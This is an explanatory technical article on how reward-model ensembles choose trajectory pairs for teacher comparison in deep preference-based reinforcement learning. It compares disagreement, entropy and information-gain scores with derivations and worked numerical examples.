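# Disagreement and entropy criteria for choosing trajectory pairs in deep preference-based reinforcement learning

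## How does a reward-model ensemble help choose which clips to compare?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward. Someone first has to write the reward function, which computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. It is easy to write one that rewards a simulated robot for moving forward, but much harder to write one for a good backflip, even though most people recognise a good backflip when they see it.

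In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher's judgments replace the reward formula. The teacher, either a person or a script, compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and a reward model learns from the answers. In the deep version, the policy and the reward model are both neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

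Human answers can cost more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers on an Atari game took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the machine that trained the agent. This is why researchers are interested in asking only about clips whose comparison will improve the reward model.

### The training loop

The system repeats five steps:

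1. The agent acts, and the system stores the states and actions along the way.
2. The system cuts segments (short clips of consecutive states and actions) out of the stored behaviour and pairs them up. A pair that goes to the teacher is a query.
3. The teacher answers each query by choosing one segment or calling them equal. A person can also decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the query.
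4. The system refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward that the model predicts.

In the 2017 system these processes ran in parallel, with clips of one to two seconds. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm that many later studies build on, alternates between them instead. At fixed intervals it makes a batch of queries, refits the reward model, and recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new model, so the policy can keep learning from old experience.

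The system has to keep requesting comparisons throughout training, because a better policy visits states that the early clips never showed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent in the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. Each time the system chooses queries, it therefore uses a reward model that is still partly wrong.

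### From predicted rewards to a preference

The reward model outputs a number for a single step, while the teacher's answer concerns two whole segments. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects them. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the predicted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

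$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

This probability is the preference predictor. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential shows that it depends only on the difference $d$ between the two sums, so $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every predicted reward does not change the probability, so the answers determine how much better one clip is than another but not the zero point of the reward scale.

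To fit the model, the system minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of answers,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D} \mu(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1],$$

where the minus sign applies to both terms and $\mu$ encodes the answer: (1, 0) if the teacher prefers the first segment, (0, 1) for the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

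For two segments of three steps each, the model might predict rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for segment A, which sum to 2.0, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for segment B, which sum to 1.0. The difference $d$ is 1, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If the teacher picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training moves the two sums slightly further apart. If the teacher picks B, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly, because the slope of the loss with respect to $d$ has magnitude 0.73 instead of 0.27. If the teacher reports a tie, training pulls the sums together.

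People also misclick. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer about two very unequal clips produces a very large loss, and training would distort the model to fit that answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. The *preference comparisons* module of imitation, an open-source library for reward learning, makes the same adjustment by mixing the model's probability with 0.5. With a 10% noise rate, the 0.73 above becomes 0.71, and all predictions stay between 0.05 and 0.95.

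### Why train several reward models?

A few hundred answers are too few to determine which reward function a neural network learns. Many different functions fit the same answers equally well but make different predictions on clips unlike any the teacher has judged. Training finds one of these functions, and a single network's output doesn't show which predictions are supported by the answers and which are due to chance in training.

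To build an ensemble, the system trains several reward models, usually three, on the same task and compares their predictions. The members differ partly because each network starts from its own random weights, and gradient descent takes it to its own solution. Christiano and colleagues also give each member different training data. They draw a sample as large as the full set of answers, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. With 700 answers, a member misses about 257 on average, a little over a third. This resampling is called bagging, and the imitation library builds it into its ensemble trainer. Many later reward-model ensembles skip it and rely on random seeds alone.

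Suppose the three members estimate the reward difference between segments A and B as 1.0, 2.2 and −0.8. The corresponding probabilities that A is preferred are 0.73, 0.90 and 0.31. Two members predict a preference for A and one for B, a disagreement that the first network alone could not reveal. Ideally, members disagree like this where preference labels are missing and agree where they are plentiful. This is not guaranteed, because three networks of the same design, fitted to overlapping data, can make the same mistake.

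Besides helping to choose queries, the ensemble provides the reward that the policy trains on. In the 2017 system, this is the average of the members' rewards after rescaling each one. Lee and colleagues say they used three models in PEBBLE to make reward learning more stable, a reason separate from query selection.

A single network can also supply the ensemble's predictions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) draws ten predictions from an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index as an extra input and gives a different prediction for each index. The method uses the variance of those predictions to pick its queries, and refits the model after every answer.

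### Scoring a pool and keeping the top

No system can score every possible pair. An agent that has lived through 100 episodes of 1,000 steps has left behind 95,100 different segments of 50 steps, which make about 4.5 billion pairs. Systems therefore score a random sample:

1. Draw a candidate pool of random pairs, larger than the number of queries to ask. Christiano and colleagues draw ten times as many.
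2. For each pair, sum the predicted rewards over both segments and compute the preference probability, once per ensemble member if the score needs all of them.
3. Turn those probabilities into a single score.
4. Sort the pool by score and send the top pairs to the teacher.

The procedure has barely changed since 2017. The *imitation* library implements it almost exactly and lets users set the pool size. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, tests the same tenfold pool. *UBP2* (2026) changes only step 3, where it adds the mean of the members' probabilities to their standard deviation.

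The two longest-used scores for step 3 are disagreement and entropy. Disagreement sampling, which comes from the 2017 system, picks the pairs whose predicted preference varies most across ensemble members. Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted preference has the highest entropy, which means the prediction is closest to a coin flip. Lee and colleagues added it in PEBBLE to settle the pairs nearest the boundary between "first is better" and "second is better".

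An ensemble produces more than one probability, so an entropy criterion must specify which one it uses. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, defines entropy on the output of one preference predictor, which we call single-predictor entropy. Disagreement can only be computed with an ensemble. Both criteria are alternatives to uniform sampling, which picks pairs at random without scoring them. In the published B-Pref code, one command-line number selects the method (0 for uniform, 1 for disagreement, 2 for entropy), so the three can be compared while the rest of the loop stays the same.

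Scoring candidate pairs takes some extra computation but none of the teacher's time, so even a mediocre score could be worth using. A bad score could do worse than random selection, however, because choosing only the top-scoring pairs concentrates the whole batch on whatever feature raises the score.

### The value of an answer

Neither score measures what the designer actually wants, which is a better agent. Decision theory has a name for that quantity, the expected value of information: how much the agent should improve, on average, once it has the answer. Let $V(\pi \mid \mathcal D)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, averaged over the reward functions that remain plausible after the answers $\mathcal D$. For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$, the standard definition is

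$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, \mathcal D)\, \max_\pi V(\pi \mid \mathcal D \cup \{(q,y)\}) \;-\; \max_\pi V(\pi \mid \mathcal D).$$

This measure finds the best policy given each possible answer, averages how well those policies would perform, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts how well the best policy would perform without the query. A query has zero value if no answer could change the choice of policy, even if the answer would greatly change the reward model.

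The maximum inside the sum is hard to compute. For a pool of 1,000 pairs with two possible answers each, the system would have to refit the reward model and retrain the policy 2,000 times to choose a single query, then estimate how well each policy performs over all the trajectories it might produce. Lee and colleagues call the computation intractable because of this last step. Christiano and colleagues also name the expected value of information as the ideal, but they describe their own variance score as a crude approximation and leave choosing queries by expected value of information to future work.

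In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* used policies simple enough to maintain a probability distribution over all of them. One of its two methods generated a set of candidate queries, computed how far each possible answer would shift that distribution, and asked the query with the largest expected shift. This measures change in belief rather than improvement in behaviour, and the paper named the computation it required as its key disadvantage. The other method needed less computation. It drew two policies from the distribution, ran both from the same starting state, and asked the expert to compare the results if the behaviours differed enough. They adapted this method from query-by-committee, in which a learner asks for an example's label when two plausible classifiers disagree about it. Christiano and colleagues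 follow this work closely in how they elicit answers, with the ensemble as the committee.

### Why the teacher is usually a script

Almost all the evidence on these criteria comes from scripted teachers. The experimenter takes a task that already has a reward function, hides the function from the agent, and has a script answer each query by choosing the segment with the larger total reward. Such a task doesn't need a teacher, but its known reward function lets the experimenter measure the trained agent's true reward, which is impossible when the preference exists only in a person's mind.

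A scripted teacher also makes it practical to repeat experiments. Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot from run to run, so a fair test needs many runs. To compare three sampling schemes on one task, Lee and colleagues trained ten agents per scheme with 1,400 queries each, or 42,000 queries in all. At the three to five seconds that contractors took per query in the 2017 study, a person would need 35 to 58 hours to answer them. In that study, the curves for robot tasks average five runs with a scripted teacher and show one run with human teachers.

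Scripts differ in ways that affect query selection. When two segments have equal reward, the 2017 script reports a tie, while the basic teacher in B-Pref picks the second segment. Both give a definite answer even when the difference is tiny. The default script in imitation samples its answer from the Bradley-Terry probability, so it picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the true rewards differ by 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* rescales the true reward until the average preference probability reaches 0.9, to keep the noise comparable across tasks.

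Christiano and colleagues found that human answers on the robot tasks ranged from half as efficient as scripted answers to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where people did clearly better, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. Lee and colleagues consider tests with only a perfect teacher unrealistic, and B-Pref adds scripted teachers that make mistakes or skip queries. A score that favors close calls will send such teachers the pairs that are hardest to judge.

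## What do the disagreement and entropy scores measure?

Both scores are computed from the predictions of an ensemble of $N$ reward models. For each candidate pair, member $i$ predicts a reward gap $d_i$ between the two segments, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into a probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-d_i})$ that the teacher prefers the first segment. The average of the $p_i$ is $m$. Published methods differ in which variance and which entropy they compute from these numbers, and the choice can change which pairs the teacher labels.

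### Disagreement

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues define disagreement as the variance of the members' preference probabilities:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - m)^2.$$

$V$ is zero whenever all members give the same probability, whether that is 0.5 or 0.99. Its maximum is 0.25, reached when half the members are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other. Three members cannot split evenly, so their maximum is 2/9, or about 0.22. The three members in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.73, 0.90 and 0.31, have a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.062. Using the standard deviation, or dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$, changes the scores but not the order of the pairs.

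The variance of the predicted gaps $d_i$ is a different score from the variance of the probabilities, because the sigmoid that converts gaps into probabilities is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a gap of zero and about 0.018 at a gap of 4. If three members predict gaps of 4, 6 and 8, they disagree widely about how much better the first segment is, but their probabilities all lie between 0.98 and 1. That pair has 16 times the gap variance of a pair with predicted gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but less than a hundredth of its probability variance.

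Gaps of this size can easily occur. Lee and colleagues bound each step's predicted reward between −1 and 1 and compare segments of 50 steps on their locomotion tasks, so an average difference of 0.08 per step produces a gap of 4. At that point the teacher's answer will probably confirm what every member already predicts, because the teacher reports only which segment is better, not by how much. This is a reason to measure the spread in probabilities, but the policy trains on the rewards themselves, so errors in the size of a gap can still affect it.

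Taking the variance of each segment's predicted return separately would be harder to defend, because the answers do not fix the zero point of the reward scale. Two members can agree on every comparison while one predicts a higher return than the other for every segment, and this score would count that offset as disagreement. The subtraction in $d_i$ removes the offset when the segments are equally long.

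Software and papers use "disagreement" for several of these scores. The imitation library can compute the variance of the "logit", the "probability" or the "label". The default is the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals the gap $d$ under the Bradley-Terry formula. The library's active selection therefore uses gap variance by default, while B-Pref defines disagreement with probabilities. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues write "high variance across ensemble reward models", which could mean either.

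The label option replaces each member's probability with a vote for one segment. If a fraction $v$ of the members votes for the first segment, the score is $v(1-v)$. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) use this version in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* to choose queries from recorded behaviour. They attribute the calculation to Christiano and colleagues, whose description of their method fits either votes or probabilities. With three members, the score is 0 if the vote is unanimous and 2/9 if it is split. All split pairs therefore get the same score, whether the members' probabilities are 0.51, 0.52 and 0.49 or 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01.

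### Three quantities called entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an answer with two possibilities, one of which has probability $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when the answer is certain and peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats when $p = 0.5$. It falls steadily as $p$ moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest entropy of a single network's prediction is the same as ranking them from smallest to largest absolute predicted gap.

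Truong's lecture slides on active learning, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, list two other scores of this kind. Margin sampling picks the item with the smallest difference in probability between its two most likely labels, and least-confidence sampling picks the item whose most likely label has the lowest probability. With only two possible labels, both rank items in the same order as entropy.

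An ensemble supplies several probabilities, and there are three common ways to get one entropy from them:

- Mean-prediction entropy, $H(m)$, averages the members' probabilities and then takes the entropy of the average.
- Average member entropy, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$, takes each member's entropy and then averages the results.
- Single-predictor entropy takes the entropy of one preference predictor's probability and ignores any spread between members.

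PEBBLE defines the entropy score as $H(P_\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the reward model's parameters, but does not specify how its three models enter the formula. B-Pref specifies a single predictor, which could be one member of its ensemble or the result of averaging the members' rewards and applying the Bradley-Terry formula once. Averaging rewards is not the same as averaging probabilities. If the members predict reward gaps of 10, −1 and −1, the average gap gives a probability of 0.935, while the average of the three probabilities is 0.51. A single extreme prediction can dominate the average gap, but it can move the average of three probabilities by at most a third.

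When the members agree, all these versions give the same number. They differ most when members are confident in opposite directions. Such a pair has high mean-prediction entropy, because the averaged probability is near 0.5, but low average member entropy, because each member's own probability is near 0 or 1. "Entropy sampling" may therefore favor these pairs or avoid them, depending on which version an experiment uses.

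### Two ways to divide up the uncertainty

The difference between mean-prediction entropy and average member entropy is a useful score in its own right. Suppose that one member of the ensemble is right and that each is equally likely to be the one. The teacher's answer is then evidence about which member it is. Information gain is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce that uncertainty. Shin and colleagues give the general formula, which they credit to a 2011 paper by Houlsby and others:

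$$I(\theta; Y \mid \mathcal D) = H(Y \mid \mathcal D) - \mathbb E_{\theta}\big[H(Y \mid \theta, \mathcal D)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the teacher's answer, $\theta$ the parameters of the reward function and $\mathcal D$ the answers so far. An ensemble approximates the average over all plausible $\theta$ with an average over its members. The entropy of $Y$ then becomes $H(m)$, and the expected entropy becomes the average member entropy. Rearranging gives

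$$\underbrace{H(m)}_{\text{mean-prediction entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

Information gain can never be negative. To see why, measure how far each member's prediction lies from the average with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

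$$D(p_i \,\|\, m) = p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m} + (1-p_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-m}.$$

In the average of the members' divergences from their mean $m$, the terms that contain $\ln m$ and $\ln(1-m)$ add up to $H(m)$, and the other terms add up to minus the average member entropy. This average therefore equals the information gain. Each divergence is zero if $p_i = m$ and positive otherwise, so information gain is zero only when all members give the same probability.

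Variance splits in the same way. Code the answer as 1 if the teacher prefers the first segment and 0 if not. An answer that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which also peaks at $p = 0.5$ and ranks pairs exactly as $H(p)$ does. By the definition of variance, the average of the $p_i^2$ is $m^2 + V$, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = m - (m^2 + V) = m(1-m) - V,$$

and therefore

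$$m(1-m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + V.$$

Both equations split the ensemble's total uncertainty about the answer into the average uncertainty of its members and the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which member to believe. For the members at 0.73, 0.90 and 0.31, the entropies are 0.65 = 0.51 + 0.14 nats and the variances are 0.2284 = 0.1668 + 0.0616.

The variance equation also implies that pairs with high disagreement always have fairly high mean-prediction entropy. Since $p_i(1-p_i)$ is never negative, $V$ cannot exceed $m(1-m)$, so a pair with a disagreement of 0.1 or more must have a mean prediction between about 0.11 and 0.89. However, high mean-prediction entropy does not imply high disagreement. If every member predicts 0.5, mean-prediction entropy is at its maximum and disagreement is zero.

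### Information gain and lopsided pairs

Variance and information gain both measure how much the members differ, but they rank pairs differently. A Taylor expansion shows by how much. The second derivative of $H$ is $-1/(p(1-p))$, so near the mean

$$H(p_i) \approx H(m) + H'(m)(p_i - m) - \frac{(p_i-m)^2}{2m(1-m)}.$$

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. What remains is

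$$I = H(m) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i) \approx \frac{V}{2m(1-m)} \text{ nats}.$$

The denominator is largest at $m = 0.5$, where information gain is about twice the variance. At $m = 0.9$, information gain is about 5.6 times the variance. Information gain therefore gives more weight than variance does to pairs for which the ensemble's mean prediction strongly favors one answer.

Information gain can differ between pairs with the same variance because an unexpected answer can be strong evidence about which ensemble member is right. For example, two members might predict probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81 that the teacher prefers the first segment in pair A, and 0.59 and 0.41 in pair B. The variance is the same for both pairs. If the teacher prefers the second segment in pair A, that answer is 19 times as likely under the 0.81 prediction as under the 0.99 prediction. For pair B, the ratio is only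 1.4. The unexpected answer to pair A has just a 10% chance of occurring under the average prediction, but information gain is still about three times as high for pair A as for pair B.

The approximation holds when members differ only slightly. For the example with a disagreement of 0.062, it gives 0.135 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.141. It is less accurate when members are certain of opposite answers. For an even split, it gives 0.5 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.69. Shin and colleagues explain that information gain is highest when the individual hypotheses disagree strongly and have no clear majority. This is consistent with the extra weight on lopsided pairs, because an even split between certain members has the highest information gain overall, but of two pairs with the same small variance, the more lopsided one has the higher gain.

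A similar approximation relates gap variance to the other two scores. For small differences, the spread in probabilities is roughly the spread in gaps times the slope of the sigmoid, $m(1-m)$, so $V \approx [m(1-m)]^2\,\text{Var}(d)$. Substituting this into the formula for information gain gives $I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}m(1-m)\,\text{Var}(d)$. Suppose two pairs have the same small gap variance, but one has a mean prediction of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Gap variance ranks them equally, but the lopsided pair has 36% of the even pair's information gain and 13% of its probability variance. Imitation's default score is therefore the most likely of the three to choose lopsided pairs, and B-Pref's disagreement score is the least likely.

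### Uncertainty that more answers would remove

Truong distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and remains however much data is added. A reward model has epistemic uncertainty about clips of a robot falling backwards if its training data include no answers about such clips. Uncertainty about a person's choice between two almost identical walks is aleatoric if the person may choose differently on another day, since no number of earlier answers would make that choice predictable.

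The two equations above estimate these types separately, as long as the ensemble represents what the system does and does not know.

| Score | Formula | Type of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | $V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i(p_i-m)^2$ | Epistemic |
| Gap variance | Variance of the $d_i$ | Epistemic, about the size of the gap |
| Vote variance | $v(1-v)$ | Epistemic, ignoring confidence |
| Information gain | $H(m) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$ | Epistemic |
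| Average member entropy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$ | Aleatoric |
| Mean-prediction entropy | $H(m)$ | Both, added together |
| Single-predictor entropy | $H(p)$ for one predictor | Both, with no way to separate them |

A single predictor may output 0.5 because it has learned that two segments are equally good, or because it has learned nothing about either. Entropy sampling gives both cases the same score, but a preference label is likely to improve the model much only in the second case.

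Average member entropy is only the ensemble's estimate of how random the teacher is. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes a teacher who sometimes picks the worse segment, most often in close calls. An error-free scripted teacher has no such randomness, but the members still predict probabilities near 0.5 for segments with nearly equal predicted rewards. Some of the uncertainty that the table labels aleatoric is then ignorance that more answers could remove. The same is true early in training if all three networks predict gaps near zero because they have learned nothing yet, which makes average member entropy high and disagreement low.

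Disagreement has a different limitation, in that it does not detect errors shared by every member of the ensemble. Truong's slides derive a standard result that divides a model's expected squared error into label noise, squared bias and variance. Disagreement estimates the variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the models that training might have produced, so the members have it in common. If they all confidently make the same wrong prediction about a pair, its disagreement is zero.

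Three members also estimate the variance only roughly. If the $p_i$ were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the variance estimate would be as large as the true variance. Keeping only the top tenth of a pool ranked by this estimate makes the problem worse, since some pairs reach the top only because their three draws happened to lie far apart. Single-predictor entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate a spread, but it depends entirely on one predictor's accuracy.

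The two scores reflect a wider distinction in active learning, the study of how a learner should choose which examples to have labelled. *Active Learning with Distributional Estimates* (Roeder et al., 2012) names two main principles: refining the current decision boundary and exploring regions with few samples. Entropy sampling refines the boundary. Disagreement sampling is closer to exploration, provided that the ensemble members diverge where labels are scarce. To balance the two principles, the paper treats the estimated probability as a random variable. A reward-model ensemble does this crudely, using three draws instead of a full distribution.

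### Where the criteria came from

Active learning had versions of both scores long before deep reinforcement learning. Disagreement sampling descends from query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. The entropy score in PEBBLE is a form of uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale introduced for text classifiers in 1994. Uncertainty sampling uses a single model and selects the examples with the least certain predictions for labeling.

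The names do not divide neatly into disagreement on one side and entropy on the other. Truong lists three scores under query by committee:

- Vote entropy is the entropy of the members' votes. With two possible answers, it ranks pairs exactly as the vote variance that Shin and colleagues call disagreement.
- Consensus entropy is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities, which makes it the same as mean-prediction entropy.
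- The third score averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each member and the consensus. By the derivation above, this equals information gain.

Consensus entropy can be high even when the committee members agree. If they all predict 0.5, consensus entropy is at its maximum but there is no disagreement. Truong, however, interprets the highest consensus entropy as a sign that the members disagree the most.

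*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár, Ghahramani and Lengyel, 2011) presented information gain as a selection rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. Preference learning was therefore one of its intended uses. "Bayesian" refers to averaging over the posterior, the probability distribution over models given the existing labels. For neural networks, this distribution is too complicated to compute exactly, so a system has to approximate it with samples.

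Shin and colleagues try two sources of samples for both disagreement and information gain. One is an ensemble of reward models that start from different random seeds. The other is dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network's last layer. They use dropout during training and leave it on when scoring queries, so repeated passes give different predicted returns. Dropout needs only one trained network, but the samples share almost all of its weights, so both scores measure only the uncertainty that appears when parts of the last layer are missing.

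## When do the two scores choose different pairs?

Mean-prediction entropy includes the uncertainty within each ensemble member, while disagreement measures only the differences between members. The two scores therefore rank a pair very differently when every member is equally unsure about it. How often this happens depends largely on the size of the reward gaps the members predict.

### Four pairs scored by three members

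Suppose three ensemble members each assign a preference probability to each of four candidate pairs. These probabilities are hypothetical, and the two scores are calculated from them. Entropy is in bits, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

| Pair | Members' probabilities | Disagreement (variance) | Mean-prediction entropy | Average member entropy | Information gain |
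|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 | 0.106 | 0.795 | 0.348 | 0.447 |
| D | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

For pair C, the mean probability is 0.76. The members' predictions differ from it by 0.23, 0.23 and −0.46, and the average of the squared differences is 0.106. The entropy at a probability of 0.76 is 0.795 bits.

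If the teacher has time for two queries, disagreement sampling selects B and C, while mean-prediction entropy selects A and B. Disagreement ranks A last, tied with D. For a single query, disagreement sampling selects B, but mean-prediction entropy ties A and B because both average to 0.5, so its choice depends on how the sorting routine orders ties.

Each ensemble member predicts the same total reward for a clip and an exact copy of it, so every member gives a preference probability of 0.5, whatever the ensemble has learned. This pair has maximum entropy and zero disagreement, but a human's answer about which clip is better would teach the reward model nothing. Two quite different clips can have the same entropy and disagreement if every member happens to score them equally, and then an answer might be useful.

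Information gain measures how much the teacher's answer is expected to reveal about which member is right. If the teacher prefers the first segment of pair B, the three members' chances of being right go from a third each to 3%, 63% and 33%. The average prediction gives a 24% chance that the teacher prefers the second segment of pair C, and if so, the third member's chance of being right rises to 97%. No answer to pair A or D changes the members' chances.

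Actual systems, though, refit all the members rather than reweighting them, so an answer to pair A would usually still change every member's prediction. Zero information gain means only that the answer gives no reason to favor one current member over another.

The other versions of each score rank the pairs differently. The variance of the predicted gaps, the default in the imitation library, is 6.6 for C and 5.8 for B, which reverses the top two. Vote variance ties the two at 2/9. Single-predictor entropy depends on which ensemble member is used. The first member gives C 0.08 bits, the lowest of the four pairs, while the third gives it 0.88 bits, well above D.

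B and C are probably extreme compared with the pairs in a real pool. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured the variance of five ensemble members' preference probabilities on 37,614 pairs of language-model responses, and only 8.93% of pairs exceeded 0.02. If disagreement sampling selected a tenth of a candidate pool with this distribution, its cut-off would be just below 0.02, less than a fifth of C's score. Pairs of robot clips may have a different distribution. The variance carried some information about mistakes, averaging 0.010 on pairs where the ensemble contradicted the synthetic judge and 0.006 where they agreed.

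*AERO* (2026), a method for training language models from preferences, avoids high entropy but seeks high disagreement. It discards pairs with an entropy above 0.6 nats (a probability between 0.29 and 0.71) on the grounds that they are intrinsically ambiguous. When it queries its expensive source of feedback, it fixes one response and picks the rival with the highest ensemble variance.

Whether such a filter removes pair B depends on which entropy it uses. If it used the entropy of the averaged probability, it would remove both A and B, and the variance step would pick C. If it used the average entropy of the members, it would remove A but keep B. This is closer to the filter's stated purpose, because nearly half of B's uncertainty comes from disagreement among the members and none of A's does.

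### If the spread is the same for every pair

It would be wrong to conclude that entropy sampling looks for close calls and disagreement sampling avoids them. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, derive an approximate result in which disagreement favors close calls too. They assume that each member estimates a segment's total reward with independent normal errors of the same size for every segment. Let $\Delta$ be the true reward gap of a pair and $s^2$ the variance of the members' predicted gaps. In this notation, their approximation is

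$$m \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad V \approx m(1-m)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad t = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi s^2}{8}}.$$

If $s$ is the same for every pair, so is $t$, and both $V$ and mean-prediction entropy depend only on how close $m$ is to 0.5. Both scores therefore rank the pairs from smallest to largest true gap and choose the same queries.

Under this model, the two scores can rank pairs differently only if the spread varies between pairs. Suppose one pair has a true gap of 0 and a spread of $s = 1$, and another has a gap of 3 and a spread of $s = 4$. The approximation gives the first pair a variance of about 0.04 and an entropy of 1 bit, and the second a variance of about 0.12 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. Entropy sampling would therefore choose the first pair, while disagreement sampling would choose the second, whose gap is larger but less certain.

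The assumption of equal spread is strong because it rules out ensemble members diverging more where labels are scarce. But the result explains why disagreement sampling may still select many near-tied pairs.

Mu and colleagues also tested a scripted teacher that answers at random if the returns of the two full trajectories differ by less than 30% of the recent average. On four locomotion tasks, this teacher could distinguish the trajectories in only 24% to 36% of the queries that disagreement selected, compared with 29% to 48% of those that their own method selected. They give no figure for uniform sampling, so the result does not show that disagreement selects more near-ties than chance would.

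### When the predicted gaps are large

The Bradley-Terry formula adds up rewards over the whole segment, so longer segments produce more extreme probabilities. PEBBLE and B-Pref use 50-step segments for locomotion. At that length, an average reward difference of 0.1 per step, one twentieth of the maximum the reward bounds allow, gives a total gap of 5 and a probability of 0.993.

Segments are shorter on Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE uses 10 steps and B-Pref uses 25. The next table gives the calculated scores for all three lengths when every member predicts a difference of 0.1 per step. In a unanimous pair, all three members favor the same segment, while in a split pair, one favors the other segment by the same amount.

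| Steps per segment | Predicted gap | Probability | Variance, split pair | Mean-prediction entropy, split pair | Mean-prediction entropy, unanimous pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.983 | 0.840 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.160 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.216 | 0.921 | 0.058 |

With 10-step segments, mean-prediction entropy barely separates pairs where the ensemble members disagree about which segment is better from pairs where they all agree. With 50-step segments, it separates them almost completely, even though the members' reward estimates for each step are the same. Two experiments that both use "entropy sampling" can therefore select quite different kinds of pairs just because one uses longer segments.

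In the limit where all three members are saturated, each predicts a probability of practically 0 or 1, so they either agree or split two to one. If they agree, variance and mean-prediction entropy are both 0. If they split, the variance is 2/9 and the mean-prediction entropy is 0.918 bits. The two scores therefore rank the pairs identically, and with either one the teacher receives the pairs on which the members disagree. Because average member entropy is zero, mean-prediction entropy equals both information gain and vote entropy.

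Training pushes the members towards this limit if the teacher is consistent. The loss on a correctly predicted answer keeps falling as the gap grows, so gradient descent widens the gap until training stops or the rewards reach their bound.

Near the limit, small differences between split pairs still affect how each score ranks them. In the table, as the members become more confident, the variance of a split pair rises towards 2/9 and its mean-prediction entropy falls towards 0.918 bits. If there are more split pairs than queries, disagreement sampling will tend to choose the pairs with the most confident members, while mean-prediction entropy will tend to choose pairs with less confident members.

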